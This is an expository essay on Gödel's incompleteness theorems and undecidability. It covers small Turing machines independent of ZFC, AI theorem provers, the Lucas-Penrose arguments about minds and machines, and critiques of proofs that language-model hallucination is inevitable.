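Six states already lead to questions that nobody can answer. Dos Santos, Veeriah and colleagues (2026), in *At the Limits of Computability*, give the rules for a six-state machine called Antihydra. Its tape regularly takes a form that encodes two numbers, a and b, which start at 0 and 4:

- If b is even, a goes up by 2 and b becomes 3b/2 + 2.
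- If b is odd and a is above 0, a goes down by 1 and b becomes (3b + 3)/2.
- If b is odd and a is 0, the machine halts.

The first pairs are (0, 4), (2, 8), (4, 14), (6, 23), (5, 36) and (7, 56). If b is odd about half the time, as in a series of coin tosses, then a grows by about half a unit per step on average and the machine almost certainly runs forever, though nobody has proved that it does. John Conway showed in 1972 that no program can answer every question of this general type, but his result doesn't show that any particular case is independent. Dos Santos and colleagues call it speculative that six-state machines come anywhere near the limits of ZFC.

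Machines at the other end of the scale certainly exceed those limits. One such machine lists the theorems of ZFC and halts if it finds 0 = 1, so it runs forever if and only if ZFC is consistent. If ZFC is consistent, it cannot prove that this machine runs forever, nor can it prove the value of BB(n), where n is the machine's number of states. If ZFC proved that BB(n) = b, it could also prove by direct calculation that the machine does not halt within b steps. Together, these results would prove that the machine never halts, and therefore that ZFC is consistent.

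In 2016, Adam Yedidia and Scott Aaronson built the first explicit Turing machine whose halting ZFC cannot settle. It had 7,910 states and relied on a combinatorial statement by Harvey Friedman whose independence proof remains unpublished. Stefan O'Rear reached 748 states that same year. According to BusyBeaverWiki's *Logical independence*, the record then fell slowly to 432 by August 2025, and from 432 to 215 between 11 and 21 October 2026. Vladimir Reshetnikov found the 215-state machine, the smallest on the wiki's list in early November, and formalised the result in Rocq with Claude's help.

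Part of the reduction in states comes from replacing ZFC with a simpler theory that is consistent if and only if ZFC is. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) pointed out that the theory behind the 230-state machine seems to need only one axiom scheme.

Several famous problems lie between these extremes. Blanchard and colleagues mention machines with 15 and 25 states that halt only if certain conjectures are false. BusyBeaverWiki's September *TMBR* (2026) lists a preprint with a 120-state machine for the Riemann hypothesis.

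| States | What some machine of this size would settle | Status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | BB(5) | proved |
| 6 | Whether Antihydra halts | open |
| 15 | Whether every power of 2 above 256 has a digit 2 in base 3 (a conjecture of Paul Erdős) | open |
| 25 | Goldbach's conjecture | open |
| 120 | The Riemann hypothesis | open |
| 215 | Whether ZFC is consistent | ZFC cannot prove it, if it is consistent |

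The smallest n for which ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(n) is therefore from 6 to 215. Aaronson has conjectured that it is at most 20, and at most 10 for PA. If he is right, ZFC fails to prove the value of BB(n) for some n smaller than the number of states in the machine for Goldbach's conjecture. That would not make Goldbach's conjecture independent, because ZFC cannot prove the value of BB(20) if there is even one 20-state machine that never halts but that ZFC cannot prove never halts.

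### A learning problem that ZFC cannot settle

In 2019 Shai Ben-David and four colleagues found a case of independence in the theory of machine learning. Their problem resembles a website's problem of choosing which visitors to target with advertisements. In a simple version, each visitor is a real number between 0 and 1, and an unknown probability distribution puts all its weight on finitely many of these numbers. A learner sees a random sample from the distribution and must name a finite set of numbers that, with probability at least 2/3, carries at least 2/3 of the weight. The same sample size must work for every such distribution.

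For natural numbers this is easy, because the learner can name every number up to the largest in the sample. A new draw exceeds the largest of m earlier draws with probability at most 1/(m + 1), and a short calculation shows that eight draws are enough.

For real numbers, the same rule would name an infinite set. But if the continuum hypothesis is true, we can reorder the reals so that the predecessors of each number x can be put in a numbered list. The learner finds the sampled number x that comes last in this order. It then names x and every number on x's list up to and including the last sampled one. This set is finite, contains the whole sample and depends on only two of the sampled numbers, so a similar calculation shows that 17 draws are enough.

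A version with more layers works if the set of reals is two, three or any larger finite number of steps above the natural numbers in size. If the set of reals is larger than every such size, no learner succeeds. ZFC cannot rule out either case, so it cannot settle whether the problem is learnable.

These learners are not programs. Ben-David and his colleagues traced the result to defining a learner as any mathematical function, computable or not. No program can compute the rearranged order, and no computer receives a real number with infinitely many digits. If the website stores each visitor as a 64-bit number, only 2⁶⁴ visitors are possible, and the learner can meet the definition by naming them all. Questions about programs and finite data are arithmetical, so the continuum hypothesis cannot affect them. The theorem still matters to learning theorists because it rules out a simple numerical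 measure of which problems are learnable in this very general setting, such as the one that exists for ordinary classification.

### What AI provers have done, and why they fail

An AI system that writes proofs in ZFC is searching the same set of theorems as a mathematician working in ZFC, and neither can prove or disprove a sentence that is independent of ZFC. Many AI systems write their proofs in Lean, whose logic is somewhat stronger. Lean's logic can prove that ZFC is consistent, and hence that the 215-state machine runs forever, but if it is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency.

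AI systems have become much better at finding proofs in 2026. In May, an internal OpenAI model found a counterexample to a conjecture Erdős made in 1946 about how often the same distance can occur between points in the plane, as recounted in Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of related results. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and that each result took, on average, about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro.

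Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results come with Lean versions. It also reports that OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts on 7 October because of a sign error, and revised 14 others. A Lean proof removes most of the doubt about such errors if the formal statement is the intended one and the checker works, but it can be very long. The proof about distances took 18 pages in ordinary prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean.

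The best public record of failures comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation. Thomas Bloom, who maintains a catalogue of Erdős's problems, chose 68 that he considered important and difficult. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) describes a test in which five models had one attempt at each problem, with $300 and 72 hours to produce a proof or disproof in Lean. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two, and the other models solved none. In further attempts with larger budgets, Astra solved three more, at a total cost of over $220,000.

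Every failed attempt in the main test ended because the budget ran out. An attempt on an independent problem would end the same way, so we cannot tell from the failures alone whether independence played any part.

Astra failed in two of its four attempts at the first problem in Bloom's catalogue, and in two of three attempts at each of two others. The other attempts at these problems succeeded, so independence cannot explain the six failures. By 29 October, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, many of them from OpenAI's release. Astra had failed to solve twelve of those 17 at the start of September, so those twelve were difficult but not independent.

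The same has happened with small Turing machines. BusyBeaverWiki attributes a sharp rise in solved six-state machines in September largely to AI solvers. Its count of unsolved ones fell from 964 to 797 in about three weeks. It also reports that on 3 November mxdys confirmed, in Rocq, solutions to 22 cases for machines with two states and five symbols. People had found these solutions with the help of GPT-6 and another AI prover, Aristotle.

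Few, if any, failures of AI provers have been traced to independence. Some of the remaining problems may be independent of ZFC, but showing this would take a separate, usually difficult proof. Such a proof would also earn no credit on Epoch's benchmark, which accepts only a proof or disproof of the statement itself.

Some problems can be independent only if they have particular answers. Bloom's list includes the Hadwiger–Nelson problem, which is to find the fewest colours needed to colour every point of the plane so that no two points at distance 1 share a colour. When Epoch compiled the benchmark in August 2026, the possible answers were 5, 6 and 7. Erdős and Nicolaas de Bruijn proved in 1951 that if the plane needs a given number of colours, so does some finite set of its points. Tarski's decision method for the real numbers can determine whether a given finite pattern of unit distances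 fits in the plane. So if the answer is 7, some finite pattern needs seven colours, and a long enough calculation would prove it. If the answer is 5 or 6, a proof must also show that no finite pattern needs more colours. That statement is a Π₁ sentence, which could be true but unprovable in ZFC.

### Can machines propose new axioms?

A program that only searches for proofs in ZFC will never settle a sentence independent of ZFC. Mathematicians can respond to independence by adopting another axiom, and Gödel's theorems don't prevent a program from doing the same. Set theorists have studied many axioms that assert that extremely large infinite sets exist. One of these involves sets called *subtle cardinals*, and adding it to ZFC gives a theory that proves that the 215-state machine runs forever. But that theory has limits too. In February 2026 Matthew House built a 493-state machine that searches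 it for a contradiction.

A program could also add axioms by a fixed rule, such as always adding the statement that everything it has accepted so far is consistent, but Gödel's theorem still applies to the resulting theory. Turing studied such sequences of theories in 1939, including ones that continue past all the finite stages. He found that for every true Π₁ sentence, some way of continuing the sequence leads to a theory that proves it. But the proof depends on choosing the right continuation, which can have the answer built into it, and no program can choose correctly in every case.

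Any sentence can serve as an axiom, so the hard part is finding a reason to believe it. Consistency is not enough, as PA + ¬Con(PA) shows. Set theorists defend their larger axioms by pointing to useful consequences, connections with other parts of mathematics, and decades of work without a contradiction. A program can assess this kind of evidence, well or badly, and the theorems do not show that people must do it better. Some philosophers believe that people also have a direct insight into mathematical truth that no machine could share, but that claim needs a separate argument.

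AI systems have already contributed to the study of axioms. People used ChatGPT to find the 254-state and 230-state machines for ZFC. In November 2026, theHigherGeometer (2026) shared a report that GPT-6 Astra had come up with a new argument showing how to translate *New Foundations*, an alternative set theory, into a close relative of it. Claude converted the proof into Lean. The argument is the basis for a 192-state machine that halts only if New Foundations is inconsistent. ZFC is stronger than New Foundations and can prove that this machine runs forever, so the machine doesn't beat the 215-state record for ZFC.

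These results compare theories that people had already proposed, or provide shorter substitutes for them. They give no reason to accept an axiom stronger than ZFC. Set theorists do not seem to have adopted any such axiom proposed by an AI system, though ZFC has had essentially the same axioms since about 1930.

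## Do the theorems show that human minds are not machines?

Several philosophers have tried to get that separate argument from Gödel's theorem itself. The best-known attempt is *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), in which J. R. Lucas of Oxford argued that the theorem shows minds are not machines. He reported that almost every mathematical logician he had asked confessed to similar thoughts but was reluctant to commit himself. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* points out that if Lucas is right, no machine could have all the cognitive abilities of a human being, even in principle.

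### Lucas's argument

1. A machine has finitely many kinds of operation and finitely many built-in assumptions. We can write these down as rules and axioms, so the arithmetical sentences that the machine can produce as true are the theorems of some formal system F.
2. If F is consistent and contains simple arithmetic, it has a Gödel sentence G that it does not prove. The machine therefore cannot produce G as true.
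3. A person can follow Gödel's argument and see that G is true.
4. So the person can do something that the machine cannot, and the machine is not an adequate model of the person's mind.
5. The same goes for every machine, so no machine is an adequate model of a mind.

One reply is that a better machine could produce G, and Lucas agrees. He compares the dispute to a game in which the mechanist (someone who thinks that minds are machines) first names a specific machine, and Lucas answers with a sentence that this machine cannot produce. The mechanist may then name a better machine, but Lucas can answer again with a different sentence. If minds are machines, some single machine can do everything a mind can, so one failure per machine is enough for his argument, however trivial the sentence.

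Lucas also rejects a machine that keeps adding Gödel sentences to its axioms by a fixed rule, since Gödel's theorem still applies to the resulting system. Letting the machine make random choices does not help either, because if it may choose only between valid steps, everything it could produce is still a theorem of one system.

Lucas is right about all of this. The argument fails at step 3.

### Does the person know that the machine is consistent?

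Gödel's proof shows only that G is true *if* F is consistent, so to see that G is true, a person has to know that F is consistent. Raatikainen traces this objection to the philosopher Hilary Putnam in 1960.

It is easy to construct a theory that nobody knows to be consistent. Let F be PA with Goldbach's conjecture as an extra axiom. If the conjecture is false, PA can verify a counterexample, so F is inconsistent. If the conjecture is true, all of F's axioms are true, so F is consistent. F's Gödel sentence is therefore true exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is, and Lucas would have to settle the conjecture to see that the sentence is true. We can replace the conjecture with "program p never halts" for any program p, so a person who could always tell whether a theory is consistent could solve the halting problem.

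Experts have been wrong about the consistency of theories far simpler than a model of a mind. Raatikainen lists Frege, Curry, Church, Quine, Rosser and Martin-Löf as logicians who seriously proposed theories that turned out to be inconsistent. Quine's 1940 book ended with a proof of Gödel's theorem for the system it introduced, but Rosser later showed that the system was inconsistent, so its Gödel sentence was false.

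Lucas answers that F is supposed to be a model of him, so it is consistent if he is. Putnam had suggested to him that people might be inconsistent machines. Lucas replied that people do contradict themselves but withdraw one of the two claims when they notice, whereas an inconsistent system proves everything. He regards human contradictions as malfunctions. He also points out that the second incompleteness theorem rules out only a formal proof of a system's consistency within that system, and he thinks a mind can have good informal reasons to consider itself consistent.

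Even if we grant Lucas all this, he can conclude only that if he is F, then F is consistent and G is true. A machine that was F could reach the same conclusion. Lucas wants to show that he is not F, but if he succeeds, he loses his only reason for thinking that F is consistent, and therefore his reason for asserting G.

Paul Benacerraf drew a more modest conclusion in 1967. As Raatikainen summarises it, I may be a Turing machine, but if so I cannot find out which one. Even this may be too strong, because, as John Burgess observed, I might still discover which machine I am by empirical research, although I could not prove it from self-evident premises. Chalmers (1995) explains in *Minds, Machines, and Mathematics* why such a discovery would not cause a contradiction. Someone who studied their own brain would be using evidence from outside F, and Gödel's theorem limits only what F can prove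 with its own resources.

### Turing's reply

Turing had answered arguments of this kind before Lucas published his. In a lecture to the London Mathematical Society in 1947, he said that the theorems apply to machines that are meant to be infallible, and place no limit on the intelligence of a machine that is not. In a 1950 article he added that people also make mistakes, and that someone who catches one machine in a mistake has won a "petty triumph" over that machine alone. Lucas (2003), in *Minds, Machines and Gödel*, recalls writing his original paper in the wake of this article.

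Lucas dealt with the second point through his game. He answered the first by claiming that a fallible machine that corrects itself would still be subject to Gödel's theorem. The logician Hartley Rogers had suggested a machine that provisionally accepts unproved sentences and drops them if they lead to a contradiction. Lucas replied that such a machine still follows definite rules, and that we can therefore construct a Gödel sentence for it.

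Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to every set of sentences a machine could come to accept. A program could start by accepting every Π₁ sentence, such as Goldbach's conjecture or Con(PA), then test them all in parallel, one number at a time, and withdraw a sentence if it finds a counterexample. It eventually withdraws every false Π₁ sentence and keeps every true one, including the consistency sentence of every consistent theory. Gödel's theorem doesn't apply to the sentences it never withdraws, because no program can list them.

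This program would be a poor mathematician because at any given time nobody can tell which of the sentences it still accepts are false. But it shows that Turing was right about fallible machines. A program that can retract sentences it has accepted may eventually accept a set of truths that no consistent theory proves in full.

### Penrose's arguments of 1989 and 1994

The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose accepts that individual mathematicians make mistakes. His argument concerns what human methods of proof can establish in principle, once people have corrected their errors. He was close to believing that the mind is a computer until he heard a Cambridge lecture course on Gödel's theorem in 1952–53, and he published his own version of the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* in 1989. In outline:

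1. Suppose that mathematicians use an algorithm F to determine what is true, and that they can know F to be sound.
2. Then they also know that F's Gödel sentence is true.
3. F does not prove that sentence, so F is not the algorithm they use after all.

The conclusion, in Penrose's words, is that mathematicians "are not using a knowably sound algorithm". Penrose (1996) notes that none of the nine commentators in a journal symposium on his second book disputed this. Chalmers, one of the nine, explicitly accepts it. Under this conclusion, mathematicians could still be using a sound algorithm that they cannot know to be sound.

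In the second book, *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose tried to close this gap in two ways. First, he argued that such an algorithm is very unlikely, because we could write it as axioms and rules, and since we would be using those rules ourselves, we should be able to see that each of them is valid. Chalmers objects that although we could translate a program that simulates a brain into axioms and rules, the rules might be as complicated as the original program, and nobody could tell by inspection whether they were valid. The AI provers in the previous section, for example, are programs, but nobody can read off a set of axioms from their numerical parameters.

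Penrose also doubts that evolution could have produced the algorithm. It would have to answer questions that go beyond the standard axioms of set theory, and such questions never affected our ancestors' survival. He suggests that natural selection favoured a general capacity for understanding, which he takes to be non-computational. But a mechanist can give the same explanation and take the capacity to be computational, so the evolutionary argument doesn't favour either side.

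Penrose's second way of closing the gap was a new argument. It is the strongest in this family, because nobody has to examine F to find out whether it is sound:

1. Suppose that F contains everything that human methods of proof can establish, or "I am F" for short.
2. My methods of proof are sound, so if I am F, then F is sound.
3. Let F′ be F with the extra axiom "I am F". Adding a true statement to a sound theory gives a sound theory, so if I am F, then F′ is sound too.
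4. So if I am F, the Gödel sentence of F′ is true.
5. I have just derived this sentence from the supposition that I am F. Since F contains all my methods, F′ must be able to derive it too. But no sound theory proves its own Gödel sentence.
6. So I am not F, and the same reasoning applies to any other system.

Chalmers thinks the fault lies in assuming that I know I am sound, and he supports this by deriving a contradiction without supposing that I am a machine. He assumes that beliefs held beyond doubt obey the same three conditions as provability in the second incompleteness theorem (for example, if I can assert A, I can assert that I believe A). He also assumes that I can assert that I believe no contradiction. The proof of that theorem then carries over, with a sentence G equivalent to "I do not believe G". Since I am certain that I believe no contradiction, I conclude that I do not believe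 G. But that conclusion is equivalent to G, so I now believe G, and therefore a contradiction.

This argument does not depend on whether a program could produce our beliefs. Chalmers concludes that we may be sound but cannot know it beyond doubt.

Penrose replies that the contradiction comes from letting beliefs range over all sentences. He restricts the argument to Π₁ sentences, and the sentence G that Chalmers constructs is not one of them, so it cannot produce the contradiction. As an example, he describes a system that asserts exactly the true Π₁ sentences and also, without contradiction, recognises in its private reflections that all its assertions are true.

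The restriction blocks Chalmers's derivation, but Penrose's conclusion still does not follow. To get from step 2 to step 4, I have to know that whatever I infer from "I am F" is true if I am F. Suppose a program whose mathematical conclusions are all correct knew the same thing about itself. It could go through Penrose's steps with its own code in place of F and reach a contradiction, so no such program has this knowledge. Penrose infers that people are not programs, but a mechanist can just as well infer that people lack the knowledge. Penrose's example does not decide between these inferences because, as he says, the system he describes is not computational.

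Penrose thinks it absurd that mathematicians might not trust their own methods of proof. But people can trust each method they use without knowing beyond doubt that everything they will ever derive is true.

Logicians who have tried to make the new argument precise have met similar problems. Shapiro, in *Mechanism, truth, and Penrose’s new argument*, finds that it seems to need notions of truth and knowability that apply to all sentences, which would make its premises inconsistent. The usual ways of restricting these notions either invalidate the reasoning or require further assumptions. *Penrose New Argument and Paradox* proves that no consistent theory formalises the argument in a straightforward way. It also finds a theory in which Penrose's overall strategy works, but calls the resulting argument implausible because it exploits a pathological feature of the theory.

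In his books, Penrose also argues that if no computer can simulate mathematical understanding, the brain must use some physical process that no computer can simulate. He argues that such a process is likely to exist only in the poorly understood region between quantum and classical physics. If the arguments from Gödel's theorem fail, they give no reason to look for such a process.

### Gödel's disjunction

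Gödel claimed less than Lucas or Penrose. In a 1951 lecture he concluded that either the human mind "infinitely surpasses the powers of any finite machine", or there are mathematical problems it can never solve, or both.

To prove this, let K be the set of arithmetical sentences that an idealised human mind can prove, and assume they are all true. Suppose a machine can list K. Then K is the set of theorems of a sound, effectively axiomatised theory, so by the first incompleteness theorem some true sentence A is not in K. The negation of A is false, so it is not in K either. The idealised mind can therefore neither prove nor refute A. Gödel called such problems *absolutely* unsolvable, because no further axiom that people could recognise as true would settle them.

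The word "idealised" is essential because real mathematicians prove only finitely many theorems, and a program can print any finite list. The disjunction is about what people could prove with unlimited time and memory and no mistakes, and it isn't obvious that this is a definite set of sentences.

Gödel believed that the first alternative was true and the second false, but did not claim to have proved it. Raatikainen attributes this belief to a somewhat Kantian idea that reason would be irrational if it asked questions it could not answer. Gödel also thought that either alternative counts against materialism. He argued that the brain seems to be a finite machine, so if the mind surpasses all such machines, it is more than the brain. He also argued that if some problems are absolutely unsolvable, mathematics cannot be our own creation, because creators know everything about what they create.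 The second inference is weak, because programmers often do not know whether the programs they create halt.

Koellner (2018), in *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, I*, asks what follows if we state all the assumptions exactly. His system, EAT, adds Tarski's clauses for truth and an operator K, for "the idealised mind can prove", to Peano arithmetic. K has four principles:

- The mind can prove every truth of first-order logic.
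- If it can prove A → B and can prove A, it can prove B.
- Whatever it can prove is true.
- If it can prove A, it can prove that it can prove A.

EAT also assumes that the mind can prove all these axioms. Koellner deliberately makes the principles generous. They credit the mind with every truth of logic, although most of these have more symbols than the observable universe has particles. If even such a powerful mind cannot be shown to surpass all machines, neither can a weaker one.

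EAT proves Gödel's disjunction, so on these assumptions Gödel was right to call it mathematically established. EAT also proves that if the mind can prove a system F to be sound, it can prove more than F. But results by William Reinhardt and Timothy Carlson show that EAT does not prove that the mind surpasses every machine. Since EAT seems to contain everything that Lucas and the early Penrose assumed, Koellner hopes this settles whether their arguments succeed.

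The idealised mind in EAT can prove every sentence of the form "if I can prove A, then A is true", yet it may still be a machine. This is compatible with Chalmers's result because his B applies to the code numbers of sentences, which lets the diagonal lemma produce a sentence about whether I believe that very sentence. In EAT, K attaches directly to a sentence, as "not" does, so the lemma cannot produce such a sentence about K. Koellner notes that the same axioms become inconsistent if K applies to code numbers. A machine can therefore have a kind of confidence in its own soundness, provided that its language limits what it can express about itself.

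Gödel told the logician Hao Wang that a solution to the paradoxes about concepts that apply to themselves, such as truth, would lead to a clear proof that the mind is not a machine. Penrose's new argument needs concepts of this kind, because "I am F" is a statement about what I can prove. *On the Question of Whether the Mind Can Be Mechanized, II* (Koellner 2018) therefore examines the argument in another system, DTK, where truth and provability can apply to sentences that contain those same notions. The disjunction can also be proved in DTK.

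### A program that a trusted verifier cannot certify

Panigrahy and Sharan have recently used Gödel's method to compare people with AI systems, without claiming that minds are not machines. One task they consider is deciding whether a given program halts on every input. An AI system A may answer "well-behaved", "not well-behaved" or "don't know".

As an earlier section explained, a system is *accurate* if it never gives a wrong answer. It is *trusted* by a group of people if they assume it is accurate. It has *human-level reasoning* if it has some chance of solving every case for which a human has a provably correct solution. The theorem is that no system has all three properties.

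In the simplest version, A always gives an answer, and the same one each time. Let g be a program that queries A about whether g is well-behaved. If A answers "well-behaved", g loops forever. Otherwise g stops at once. An accurate A cannot answer "well-behaved", because g would then loop forever and the answer would be false. So g stops and is therefore well-behaved, although A did not certify it. In this version, anyone can check the result without trusting A, by running g and watching it stop.

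The full version also covers systems that use randomness or sometimes run forever. The program g now takes two inputs, a program P and a text T:

1. g checks whether T is a genuine, complete record of A examining P and answering "well-behaved". If not, g outputs 0 and stops.
2. If T is such a record, g runs P on the inputs P and T, and outputs the word "Not" followed by whatever P outputs. (If P does not accept inputs of this kind, g simply stops.)

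If A is accurate, g halts on every input, because the check in step 1 always ends and g runs P only if A has certified P, in which case P halts too. But an accurate A can never certify g. If it did, there would be a record T of the certification. On the inputs g and T, g would then output "Not" followed by its own output on those inputs, which is impossible because no finite text equals itself with "Not" in front. Because g checks for *any* possible record, even a randomised A has no chance of certifying it.

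The paper states this last result without assuming that A is accurate, but the proof needs that assumption. A system that answers "well-behaved" to everything would also certify g. If g were then given the record of that answer, it would call itself forever and never produce an output. This does not affect the theorem, which concerns only accurate systems.

In another version, A has to say whether a program halts within a time limit, say a trillion steps. Let h be a program that runs A on this question about h itself, halts if A answers "no", and loops forever otherwise. If A is accurate, h does not halt within a trillion steps, and the proof takes only a few lines. But if A answered "no" well before the limit, h would halt in time and make the answer false. So A has to reply "don't know" unless it runs for nearly a trillion steps. Another version covers systems that give probabilities and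 always finish. Even if the probabilities only have to be within 0.25 of the correct values, there is a program that provably halts with probability at least 0.99 but on which the system always abstains.

These results depend heavily on the assumption that A is accurate. Without it, a person can prove only that *if* A is accurate, g always halts. Similarly, someone who asserts a theory's Gödel sentence has to assume that the theory is consistent. If the assumption is wrong, the conclusion may be wrong too. For example, someone who trusted the system that answers "well-behaved" to everything could use the same proof to conclude that g always halts, although it does not.

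A second machine verifier, B, could use the assumption that A is accurate just as well as a human could. The proof is short enough for B to check, so B can certify g, and it will be right if A is accurate. Only A cannot use the assumption this way, because certifying g would make the assumption false. The theorem therefore distinguishes A from any human or other machine that assumes A is accurate.

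B also has a program that it cannot certify. Panigrahy and Sharan make the same point about improved versions of A, much as Lucas did about machines that add their own Gödel sentences. But a third machine that assumes B is accurate can certify the program that B cannot, and so on. If a person's reasoning is a program, the construction also yields a program that this person cannot certify as long as they are accurate. A colleague who assumes the person is accurate could prove that program well-behaved.

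Panigrahy and Sharan distinguish their theorem from the claims of Lucas and Penrose. They say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system or to show that people are strictly superior, and they describe their result as more restricted but rigorous. By their definition, a system falls short of human-level reasoning if it fails on even one problem that a human can provably solve. An accurate and trusted system could therefore solve every other problem better than any human and still not count as human-level.

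## Do the theorems apply to language models, hallucination or the physical world?

Lucas and Penrose began with a formal system F, but many newer arguments apply Gödel's theorem to a language model, the internet or the universe without saying what the axioms are. The logician Torkel Franzén criticised earlier arguments of this kind in *Gödel's Theorem: An Incomplete Guide to Its Use and Abuse* (2005). His usual reply was that the theorem is about formal systems with a certain amount of arithmetic, and shows only that the arithmetical part of such a system is incomplete.

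The theorem's hypotheses give us four questions to ask about any supposed application:

1. Is there a definite set of sentences that counts as what the system proves? The set has to include everything that follows logically from its members.
2. Can a program list this set?
3. Is the set consistent?
4. Does it contain a basic theory of arithmetic, such as Q?

The first incompleteness theorem applies only if all four answers are yes. In that case, the system leaves undecided at least one sentence in its own language about whole numbers. The theorem gives no reason to expect undecided sentences about anything else.

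An article from the business school IMD fails this test when it treats "the entire internet used to train an AI" as a system of rules that the theorem covers. If the internet "proves" only what somebody has posted, it leaves out most of what follows from those posts. If it also "proves" everything that follows from them, it is inconsistent, because web pages contradict each other.

### Is a language model a formal system?

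A language model takes a text and calculates a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). The software around it usually picks a token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. The same question can therefore get contradictory answers on different runs.

Suppose we count every sentence a model could output as one it "proves". The standard formula for token probabilities gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could normally output every sentence and its negation, which makes the set of sentences it "proves" inconsistent.

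A more sensible choice is the set of sentences S for which the model outputs "yes" to "Is S true?" when we switch off the randomness. If the model also accepts questions of any length and always produces an answer, a program can decide whether a sentence is in the set by running the model. But no program can decide the theorems of a consistent theory that contains Q, for much the same reason that no program can solve the halting problem. So the set cannot at once be consistent, be closed under inference and contain all of Q's theorems.

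An editorial in The Indian Express granted that language models rest on probability and statistics rather than formal logic, but argued that probability and statistics "are themselves formal systems", so Gödel's theorems might still limit AI. We can write probability theory as a formal system, and if that system includes enough arithmetic, it is incomplete. But using the theory to build a language model does not make the model incomplete, just as using it to design a bridge does not make the bridge incomplete. The model multiplies and adds particular numbers rather than deriving theorems of probability theory, and Q can prove the result of every such calculation.

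Gödel's theorem limits what a model can prove in a formal system such as Lean, but the same limit applies to people who use that system.

Other limits apply to a language model because it is a program. Let d be a program that takes a program p as input, asks the model whether p outputs 1 on input p, and outputs 0 if the model answers "yes" and 1 otherwise. When d runs on its own code, it outputs 0 if the model answers "yes" and 1 if the model answers "no", so both answers are wrong. If the model answers "I don't know", d also outputs 1, so the model has failed to give the correct answer, "yes", but has not given a false one.

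*Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025) uses the halting problem to argue that every standard model must be wrong on infinitely many inputs. This is true of a model that has to choose between "halts" and "doesn't halt" for every program. If it made only finitely many mistakes, we could correct them with a table and solve the halting problem, which is impossible. But a model that may say "I don't know" can avoid these mistakes.

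Limits on running time matter much sooner than incompleteness does. Presburger arithmetic is complete and decidable, so Gödel's theorem does not apply to it, but any program would still take impractically long to decide its hardest sentences.

### What the proofs of inevitable hallucination show

*Hallucination* usually means a plausible but false statement from a language model. The best-known proof that it is unavoidable is in *Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024). The paper defines a "formal world" by a function f that gives exactly one correct output for every input. A model hallucinates with respect to f if its output still differs from f's on at least one input, however many examples of f it has trained on.

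The proof uses the same diagonal method as the halting problem. Take any collection of models that a program can list, and put every version of each model, after 0, 1, 2, … training examples, into a single list. Then list all possible inputs and define f to disagree with version 0 on the first input, with version 1 on the second, and so on. Here is a made-up example:

| | What is 2 + 2? | What is the capital of France? | Is a shark a fish? |
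| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Version 0 | **4** | Lyon | no |
| Version 1 | 5 | **Paris** | yes |
| Version 2 | 4 | Paris | **yes** |
| f | 5 | Rome | no |

Every version now differs from f somewhere. To make each version wrong infinitely often, we can make f differ on each input from all the versions up to that point in the list. Version 2 is then wrong on the third input and on every later one. A single model is a collection of one, so for every model there is some f on which it hallucinates infinitely often.

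The mathematics is correct, but f need not have anything to do with the truth. In the example, f makes Rome the capital of France because version 1 gave the right answer. Xu and colleagues argue that the formal world is part of the real world, so hallucination is inevitable there too. In Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating*, they said that for any model there is a part of the real world that it cannot learn. This does not follow from the theorem, which shows that no model can learn *every* computable function from examples. That is a real limit on learning, but it does not imply that a model must fail on the functions that matter to its users, such as the one that maps countries to their capitals.

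The definition also counts "I don't know" as a hallucination unless that is f's output. In their discussion, Xu and colleagues are more lenient and say that a model that never answers never hallucinates. They add that a model that answers any question outside its training data will hallucinate in *some* formal world. This claim is very weak, because a model that correctly outputs 15 for 7 + 8 hallucinates in the world where f gives 16.

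They also say their theorem does not cover models that use outside knowledge, such as databases or search engines. But the diagonal construction also works for a model with a fixed database, since the two together are still a program. The f it produces contradicts the database.

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) repeats the argument and concludes that hallucination-free models are mathematically impossible. Its proof starts from a computable list of *all* computable language models. If a language model is any program that answers every input, no such list exists. A program could use the list to compute f, so f would be on the list and would have to differ from itself.

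Banerjee, Agarwal and Singla (2024), in *LLMs Will Always Hallucinate, and We Need to Live With This*, appeal directly to Gödel. They consider a model that outputs the claim that its training data leave out some true facts. They argue that this output is a hallucination whether or not the claim is true. A false claim is a hallucination, and if the claim is true, nothing in the training data can verify it, which they also count as a hallucination.

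The sentence is true, since no finite database contains every fact. The proof therefore shows only that a model hallucinates by saying something true, in a sense of "hallucinate" that few users would care about. It also assumes that the model outputs this sentence, which a model need not do. And a database can support facts it does not contain. For example, the populations of two towns can be used to verify their total.

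Banerjee and colleagues call their sentence "Gödel-like", but a finite database and a formal theory are incomplete in different senses. A finite database is incomplete because it cannot contain infinitely many truths, such as 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 0 + 2 = 2 and so on, although Q proves every one of these from seven axioms. Gödel's theorem is about sentences that remain undecided even after we have added everything that follows from the axioms.

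Their next argument concerns finding a given fact in the training data. They show that no program can decide, for every program M and string c, whether c is the only input that M accepts. But a program that looks up a fact does not have to answer this question. It can go through a finite dataset from beginning to end, and the search always stops. (The paper lets the dataset "tend to infinity".)

According to *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025), these arguments conclude that models cannot detect and eliminate their own hallucinations and therefore must hallucinate. Even if models cannot detect and eliminate their hallucinations, it does not follow that they must hallucinate, because a program that cannot check its answers may still give correct ones.

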